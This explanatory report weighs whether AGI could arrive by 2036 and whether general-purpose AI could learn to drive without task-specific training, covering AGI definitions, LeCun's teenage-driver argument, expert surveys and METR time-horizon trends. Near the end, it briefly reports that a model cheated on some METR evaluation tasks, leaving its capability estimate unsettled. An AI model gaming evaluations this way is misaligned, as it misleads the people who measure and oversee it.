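# Is artificial general intelligence plausible within a decade, and could today's AI learn to drive a car without being trained for it?

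## What exactly is being asked, and why is driving used as the test?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly everything people can do with their minds. A few researchers have argued that it already exists. Most of the debate is about when it will come and whether current methods can lead to it.

The debate combines two questions. The first is whether AGI could arrive within ten years, by December 2036. The second is whether today's general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could learn to drive a car with little or no training on driving. Sceptics connect the two because an ordinary teenager learns to drive in weeks, and they take AI's failure to do the same as a sign that it lacks something general intelligence requires. The answers depend on which meanings of "general intelligence" and "learn to drive"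 are used.

### Two families of definition

Some definitions of AGI are based on breadth of skill. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI should "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test whether a system meets either definition, one compares it with people on each task in a list.

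The other family is about how efficiently a system learns. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, after allowing for what its makers built in, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from anything it had encountered before.

Accounting for experience makes a large difference to how we judge a machine that drives. Suppose a company trains a network on a million hours of recorded driving until it drives as well as people do. The network has matched people at one more task, which counts under a breadth definition, but it has shown rather little intelligence by Chollet's definition because it needed far more experience than any person gets.

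Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use this distinction to sort the published definitions into those based on what tasks AI can "do" and those based on what it can "learn" to do. They prefer learning, partly because it can be measured by how quickly an AI adapts to a new task. A definition based on doing needs an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

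Goldfeder and colleagues also object to the word "general". They argue that people are specialists in what evolution required of them. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, yet it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This dispute has little effect on the ten-year question, since "as capable as people" is a usable target whether or not people are general. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, prefers "human-level AI" for this reason, as he explains in LeCun and Manyika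 (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, and he has no doubt that machines will eventually reach that level. It matters more whether AGI is defined by what a system can do or by what it can learn, because two forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" may be predicting different events.

### How developers make a general-purpose model, and how people use it

A large language model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers (called weights or parameters) that together turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers.

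The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to every word or word-piece ("token") in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more probable. LeCun describes this process in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* and says the models of early 2024 were trained on about ten trillion tokens, which he equates with all the publicly available text on the internet. To write an answer, the finished network picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats.

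Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Supervised learning needs examples that people have labelled, and reinforcement learning needs many rounds of trial, error and reward.

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. In the usual design, as LeCun described it in the same interview, a separate vision network turns each image into a list of units much like text tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text.

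Fine-tuning is further training, done after pretraining, on a narrower set of data. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an article by LeCun and Ishan Misra, describes a network that Meta's researchers pretrained on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it named the right category 84.2 percent of the time. Because of the pretraining, the labelled stage could be much smaller. Developers of chatbots fine-tune with answers written by experts and with people's ratings of the model's own answers. Fine-tuning a model on recordings of people driving would be task-specific training, which means changing the weights using data or practice from the task itself.

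A model can also improve without any change to its weights, through in-context learning. What it has seen and done in the current session stays in its input, or "context", and affects what it does next. For example, a model that clips a traffic cone might turn earlier on the next lap because its context includes a record of the mistake. The improvement normally ends with the session, whereas a person who practises keeps most of the benefit the next day. Zero-shot use is more demanding, because the model attempts a task with no training on it and no worked examples.

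The best-known argument about AI and driving is about sample efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience.

### The 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice

That argument comes from LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He has made the same comparison in talks, essays and interviews since before 2020.

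LeCun's estimate of how long a person takes to learn to drive has varied. In the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, extracted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, he said that a person learns in 15 hours without crashing, while a car trained by reinforcement learning would have to drive off a cliff 10,000 times before it learned not to. *Learning From Observation*, his short essay about his hopes for 2020, gives 20 hours, compared with hundreds of thousands of hours for imitation learning (training a system to copy recorded human driving) and millions for reinforcement learning. "Clearly we're missing something big," he wrote.

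By 2021, in the article with Misra, the machine's side of the comparison had become "thousands of hours of data from human drivers". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) changed this to millions or billions of pieces of labelled data, plus millions of practice trials in simulation. These round numbers illustrate a point and should not be read as measurements. The human side became more consistent. LeCun (2022) asked in a lecture that April how teenagers manage with 20 hours of practice, and the teenager soon became a 17-year-old. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, added a 10-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table in one go and a house cat that plans complex actions.

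The contrast became sharper as language models improved. In the 2024 podcast interview, LeCun said that models could pass the bar exam but could not learn to drive. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that AI could now win mathematics olympiads, but that there were no cars that could "teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice like any 17 year old", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Fireside Conversation* (2026). The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy reported that when Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that fully self-driving cars did not yet exist.

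One complaint is that no car learns to drive as quickly as a person. The other, which LeCun also made in India, is that no car drives itself at all. That is too strong, because driverless taxis carry passengers within set areas of several cities. In his 2024 slides, he made the more careful claim that "unlimited Level-5" driving did not exist. Level 5 is the top grade on the car industry's scale of automation and means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

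LeCun has drawn much the same conclusion from the comparison over the years, which is that people already know how objects move and fall when they first sit behind a wheel. In a 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he used the example of a road beside a cliff. A human learner knows in advance that turning the wheel towards the drop will end badly, while a reinforcement learner without that knowledge has to fall thousands of times to find out. He agreed with the common reply that people learn fast because of their background knowledge, and said the real puzzle is how they acquired it. His answer is that babies get most of it by watching, without labels or rewards.

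From this LeCun concludes that machines need "world models". In his usage, a world model predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A driver with such a model can imagine the result of a manoeuvre before trying it. LeCun holds that language models have no world model, or only a primitive one, and that more training on text will not supply it, a claim that many researchers dispute.

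The early versions of LeCun's remark were about systems that learned to drive more or less from scratch. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has already had a great deal of pretraining. In 2021 LeCun and Misra recommended self-supervised pretraining as one of the most promising ways to give machines background knowledge. Testing a pretrained model on driving therefore helps show whether its pretraining has supplied the sort of knowledge that the teenager brings to the first lesson. LeCun expects that pretraining on text has not supplied it.

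Driving also suits the argument for practical reasons. A great many adults can do it, including people with no special talent for it. A car needs only steering, acceleration and braking, so a machine doesn't need dexterous hands to drive one. Governments already test learner drivers. Driving is also the kind of task that is hard for machines according to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Chess and integrals, which people find hard, turned out to be easy to program, while moving about in the world, which people barely think about, turned out to be difficult.

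LeCun defines intelligence in terms of learning. At the Indian summit he described it as the ability to learn new skills very quickly, and even to manage some new tasks at the first attempt without training. By that standard, a car that drives very well after millions of hours of training does not meet his challenge.

### Four readings of "learn to drive without being trained for it"

The remark never specifies what a 17-year-old can do after 20 hours. LeCun's early essay says "fairly safely", which could describe a learner with an instructor in the next seat or a person alone on a motorway at night. There are at least four things that the claim "AI can learn to drive without task-specific training" might mean. From weakest to strongest, they are:

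1. The system completes a simple course, either zero-shot or after a few tries in one session. The setting might be an empty car park with cones, at low speed, and any improvement comes from in-context learning.
2. The system reaches basic competence after some tens of hours of practice. It can handle ordinary streets and ordinary traffic, with a supervisor ready to step in.
3. The system passes an ordinary licence test, on the same terms as a human candidate. In most countries that means an exam on the rules of the road and a drive with an examiner.
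4. The system drives unsupervised on public roads as safely as people do. Nobody in the car is ready to take over, and its crash record over a long distance is no worse than that of human drivers.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested reading 1 in September 2026 with four general-purpose models and a real Toyota Corolla. LeCun's comparison with the teenager is about reading 2. His complaint that self-driving cars do not exist is about reading 4 or something stronger, since Level 5 also requires that the car can go anywhere. An enthusiast who points to a successful lap around some cones therefore doesn't contradict a sceptic who points out that no car can drive itself everywhere.

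The readings also require different kinds of evidence. A single filmed lap can establish reading 1, but reading 4 requires comparing drivers over an enormous distance because serious crashes are so rare.

Reading 2 leaves open whether the model's weights may change as it practices. Practice changes a teenager's brain, and the nearest equivalent for a model would be fine-tuning on its own 20 hours of driving. Strictly speaking, that is task-specific training, though a very small amount. If the weights can't change, the model has to keep everything it learns in its context or in notes to itself, and 20 hours of driving comes to 72,000 images at one camera frame per second. It seems fairest to allow either method, as long as total driving experience stays within tens of hours, because LeCun's comparison is about the amount of practice, not where the learner stores what it learned.

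### Driving material in the pretraining data

Every general-purpose model has learned something about driving from its training data. A collection of most of the public text on the internet will include official driving manuals, practice questions for the theory test, crash reports and advice about parallel parking. Large image collections contain many pictures of streets, road signs and cars. The developers of the leading models do not publish complete lists of their training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that it also includes dashboard-camera footage.

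*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, 2025) examined language and vision-language models on traffic rules, signs and right of way, which is roughly the written half of reading 3. It reports that models without fine-tuning on the subject may have picked up some knowledge of the rules from pretraining, but that both their knowledge and their reasoning were limited. Their weak points included questions with numbers, complicated right-of-way cases, variations in traffic signs and spatial layouts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

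Wei also reports that training on the test material, much of it text and synthetic images, improved performance on driving-related tasks that used real road data. Book knowledge of driving is therefore of some practical use to a model, and the driving manuals in its pretraining data may give it a head start.

The teenager also has a head start, after years of watching someone else drive from the passenger seat and perhaps some years on a bicycle. But neither the passenger nor the reader of manuals has turned the wheel and seen how the car responds. It therefore seems reasonable to count descriptions and pictures of driving as background, and to count records that pair what a driver saw with what the driver did to the wheel and pedals as training for the task. Engineers use such records to build systems that imitate human drivers. Researchers have also published datasets of them, so a model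 trained on a broad collection of internet data may have been trained on some. In practice, "no task-specific training" means that nobody set out to train the model to drive.

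## When do experts expect AGI?

Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to 2116. Expressed as a chance that it arrives by the end of 2036, they range from just under 10 percent to 75 percent or more. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Much of the rest arises because forecasters had different events in mind and survey designers worded their questions differently.

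### Surveys and panels of AI experts

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a small research group. In 2016 and 2022, Grace defined an expert as anyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21 percent in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so any shift in the answers may partly reflect a change of respondents.

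In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 answer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, gives about 2032 as the date for a 25 percent chance. These answers are now three years old, and 80,000 Hours thought the same researchers would probably have named earlier dates by 2025.

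The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer figures from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political events. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

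For this wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

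The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The institute's headline figure is the 2050 median, which leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by the late 2050s, though the product of two medians only approximates what a typical panellist believes. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a slightly earlier median of 2047.

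The same experts expect AI to matter a great deal well before then. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and an 11 percent chance to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35 percent chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, compared with about a 20 percent chance that the panel will have agreed by then that AGI exists. Apparently a fair number of panellists think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or before their colleagues agree that it has met it.

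### Forecasting platforms and specialist groups

People who forecast as a hobby or a profession now tend to give earlier dates than researchers do. The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030.

That estimate has changed a great deal. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before. The Metaculus median was still February 2033 on 20 June, with the middle half of the probability between March 2029 and June 2041. By 26 October the median had moved to 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The October forecasters therefore gave a 75 percent chance that the first general AI system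 would arrive by October 2036.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", has moved further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All six authors think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would be enough to automate all white-collar work.

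Their largest single reason for the update was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself is responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although they urge companies and governments to do so. Their figures therefore leave out the chance of such a slowdown.

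The group's earlier forecasts moved both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* gives one forecaster's median date for AGI as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, moved his median for an AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, he still gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

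Forecasting groups read one another's work and share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Metaculus lists the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* among the key factors for its AGI question. Eli Lifland, the update's first author, has also helped lead Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters that in 2023 put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28 percent. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are already unusually interested in AI.

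Forecasters without that interest have given much later dates. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus' definition of AGI gave a median 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT was released, which explains some of the difference.

### Laboratory heads and sceptics

The heads of the leading laboratories have mostly named dates before or around 2030. Clearer Thinking collected several of their statements from 2025 or a little earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "confident" of very powerful capabilities within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast AGI in three to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of superintelligence within "thousands of days", which could mean about five and a half years (2,000 days) or eleven (4,000 days). In *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, Quiroz-Gutierrez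 (2026) reports a firmer date from Altman and adds that rival executives expect it even sooner. Elon Musk went furthest, announcing in November 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived.

None of these statements includes a probability, and few include a definition that an outsider could check. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is a partial exception. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction falsifiable, then estimated the chance of it coming true at about 6 percent.

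The heads of AI laboratories have reasons to sound optimistic, since they need to raise money and would probably not run such companies if they expected AGI to be far away. But it would be a mistake to ignore them, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also found that they had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other forecasters had underestimated progress.

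The best-known sceptics are closer to these dates than their reputations suggest. In the 2024 podcast interview, Yann LeCun said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, which means 2034 at the earliest. *AGI Forecasting* quotes his general view of such predictions from an interview with *Time*: "It almost always takes longer". Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving AI team from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He presented this as a correction to the industry's enthusiasm, but a decade from then is 2035, so his estimate implies that AGI is plausible by the end of 2036.

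### The chance of AGI by the end of 2036

Few of the forecasts include a figure for 2036, so most figures in the fourth column below are estimates. "Own" means that the forecasters gave a figure for that date or within a few months of it. "Interpolated" means that the figure is read off a straight line between the forecasters' two nearest points, or between zero in mid-2026 and their first point. For example, the line for the LEAP experts runs from zero in mid-2026 to 20 percent at the end of 2039, which gives about 15 percent at the end of 2036. Real forecasts rarely follow straight lines, so an interpolated figure could easily be wrong by five percentage points.

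| Who and when | Event | Forecast | Chance by end of 2036 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 25% by about 2032, 50% by 2047 | About 30% | Interpolated |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Just under 10% | Interpolated |
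| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | About 15% | Interpolated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as above | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | About 20% | Interpolated from the median alone |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | First general AI system, including robotic skills | 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | About 75% | Own |
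| Lifland and colleagues, six authors, November 2026 | AI outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows development by much | 35–65% before 2028 | Higher than 35–65% | Own figure for 2027, used as a minimum |
| Heads of leading laboratories, various dates | "AGI", "powerful AI" or AI beyond human intelligence | Mostly 2027–2030 | No probability given | – |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | No probability given | – |
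| LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest, probably much later | No probability given | – |

Even in the least favourable row, the chance is nearly one in ten. So none of the groups surveyed here has called AGI within a decade implausible in the ordinary sense of the word, though they disagree about whether it is likely.

The dates of the surveys matter too. Metaculus' median fell by almost three years between June and December 2026. Interpolating from the June figures gives about a 62 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 75 percent in October. The LEAP experts answered in the spring and might well give earlier dates today. But this seems unlikely to close the whole gap, since Metaculus was already at about 62 percent roughly six weeks after the LEAP experts had in effect given 15 percent.

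### What the forecasters count as AGI

An AI that could not drive a car could still count as AGI for the LEAP panel, because the institute's definition leaves out physical work. Such an AI could also reach the milestone that Lifland and colleagues describe as automating all white-collar work. High-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts survey covers every task, including driving. One of the four conditions in Metaculus' question is about robotic manipulation.

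Requiring physical work should push dates back, since robotics has progressed more slowly than AI that works with text and code. Other Metaculus forecasts hint at this. In October 2026, its users expected the first "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, in September 2027. A smaller group of 357 users expected superintelligence about 28 months after that, which would be January 2030. Yet the median forecast for the first "general" AI was November 2030, ten months after superintelligence. Adding medians from different groups is a crude method, but the odd order would make sense if forecasters expect the robotics condition to take longest to meet.

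Physical work does not explain the gap between Metaculus and LEAP, however, since Metaculus includes robotics and has the early date, while LEAP excludes physical work and has the late one. The gap is probably partly because the two definitions are demanding in different ways. 80,000 Hours says Metaculus' definition is too strict about robots and too lax about nearly everything else, because it doesn't require AI to work independently on long projects or produce new scientific ideas. A system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and at a limited price, so a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date.

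Small changes in wording can also matter. A footnote to the LEAP results describes the event as AI surpassing "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks is an easier condition than 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation. A panellist who had the footnote in mind could reasonably have given a different year.

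Who answers probably matters at least as much as any of this. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who expect AI to change everything soon have more reason to spend time on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits experts from several fields, including some whose work has little to do with building AI.

### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much forecasts can depend on wording alone. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence, which is defined in terms of tasks, and about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later.

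The forecasts put these two milestones in the wrong order. An occupation is a set of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and talks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon does. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

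The answers about a single job are just as hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033 and a 10 percent chance by 2043. Yet interpolating from the survey's other results gives a chance of about 43 percent, roughly four times as high, that machines will be able to do every task by 2043, including everything an AI researcher does.

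80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a world in which AI is better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, because others prefer a human. The definition concerned what machines could be built to do, so this preference should not have affected their answers, though it would be sensible to consider it when forecasting employment.

Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Respondents gave dates for several particular jobs before they were asked about all occupations. Thinking about what a surgeon or an AI researcher does all day brings more difficulties to mind than the abstract phrase "every task" does. If this is right, the later dates come from more concrete thinking, though people can also overestimate difficulties they picture vividly. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that many respondents did not think very carefully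 about the questions.

In 2023, researchers put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 30 percent under one wording of the question and just under 10 percent under the other. Someone could cite the higher figure to show that researchers take AGI soon seriously, or the lower one to show that they don't, but neither is a better measure of what they believe. A fair reading is that they thought AGI by then was less likely than not, and that their answers don't support a more precise estimate.

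### Asking for a year, a probability or an opinion about colleagues

Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts depended on how they asked the question. They asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, such as 50 percent, and others for the chance that it would be reached within a given number of years. Both questions should reveal the same beliefs, but the second produced later forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls such effects "huge" and treats them as a sign that most experts have not thought much about when AGI will arrive.

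In an early wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, one of them with rapid progress, and asked panellists what share of the panel would say that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute changed the wording to say that experts expected 23 percent of the panel to choose that scenario, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. The two statements differ because a panellist could be sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it has been.

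The 2026 AGI question asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panellists who expect AGI in 2034 but think their colleagues will take five years to admit it should therefore answer 2039. Such a delay is plausible, since a few researchers already say that AGI exists and most of their colleagues disagree.

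## How are these dates worked out, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

Most people who answer a survey give a date without showing how they reached it. The AI Futures Project and a few other forecasters publish their calculations. These usually extend a trend in something measurable: the length of the tasks AI can complete, its score on an index of many benchmarks, or how much it speeds up the work of the people who build it.

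### Extrapolating the time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the "time horizon" as a measure of AI ability. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard the tasks are, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. The 50 percent is also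 an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Since 2019 the horizon of the best models has grown roughly exponentially, which gives a simple formula:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

The horizon will reach a length H after a time t = d × log2(H/H0), where H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time.

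METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A work week is 40 hours and a working month is about 167, so the horizon must grow by a factor of 4.2 before AI can do a month-long task. At that rate, the growth takes 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months. Counting from 20 November, the horizon reaches a month in early July 2027.

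The answer depends on the doubling time, d, which varies with how far back one looks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The date also depends on the success rate required. An agent that fails half of its month-long tasks would be a poor substitute for an employee, so forecasters often use the 80 percent horizon. According to Todd, that horizon reached three hours in April 2026. At about that time, the best 50 percent horizon was near 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could then measure. The 80 percent horizon therefore seems to be about a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, which would make it eight hours today. The table gives the date of the first month-long task for each combination.

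| Doubling time | Period it comes from | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | Late May 2027 | Mid-December 2027 |
| 110 days (3.6 months) | November 2026 update | Early July 2027 | Mid-March 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | Mid-August 2027 | Mid-June 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | Late December 2027 | Late March 2029 |

Much higher reliability takes longer to reach. Extending the same curve gives a 99 percent horizon about 1/200 as long as the 50 percent horizon, or roughly 12 minutes today. This figure is only illustrative, since METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon.

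To turn this trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to make two difficult judgments, assuming that the doubling will continue and choosing how long a horizon is enough for AGI. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written soon after the January release, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figures show no clear slowdown yet.

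The choice of target is more arbitrary. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would need an 80 percent horizon of three years. In the AI Futures Project's April update, he lowered the target to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, and he shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lowering the target alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. By August the group was less happy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings should speed up over time.

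The main objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. METR itself says agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests grade it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's.

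A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would delay any given milestone by only about 18 months. This assumes that the horizon on real work is growing as fast as the one on METR's tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October. If that continues, the dates in the table could be wrong by many years, but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

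Errors in measuring the horizon matter less for the same reason. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the human times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

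Cheating by the models is harder to correct for. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

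Benchmarks wear out. Once most models score close to 100 percent on a test, it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

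The parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate all the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

According to Epoch's publications from September and November 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

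The index has no level marked "AGI". Extending this line for another ten years at 14 points a year would give a score of 314, but nobody knows what a system with that score could do. Forecasters therefore tend to convert index points into another measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It converted the jump in the model's index score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which took the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. In November METR put a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at about one work week, less than half as long. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the conversion probably gave too high a number.

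All of this assumes that one point on the index means the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The Celsius scale does, because one degree is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 50. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so Lewis concludes that they cannot show whether progress is speeding up. For example, squaring every index score would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight line into an accelerating curve.

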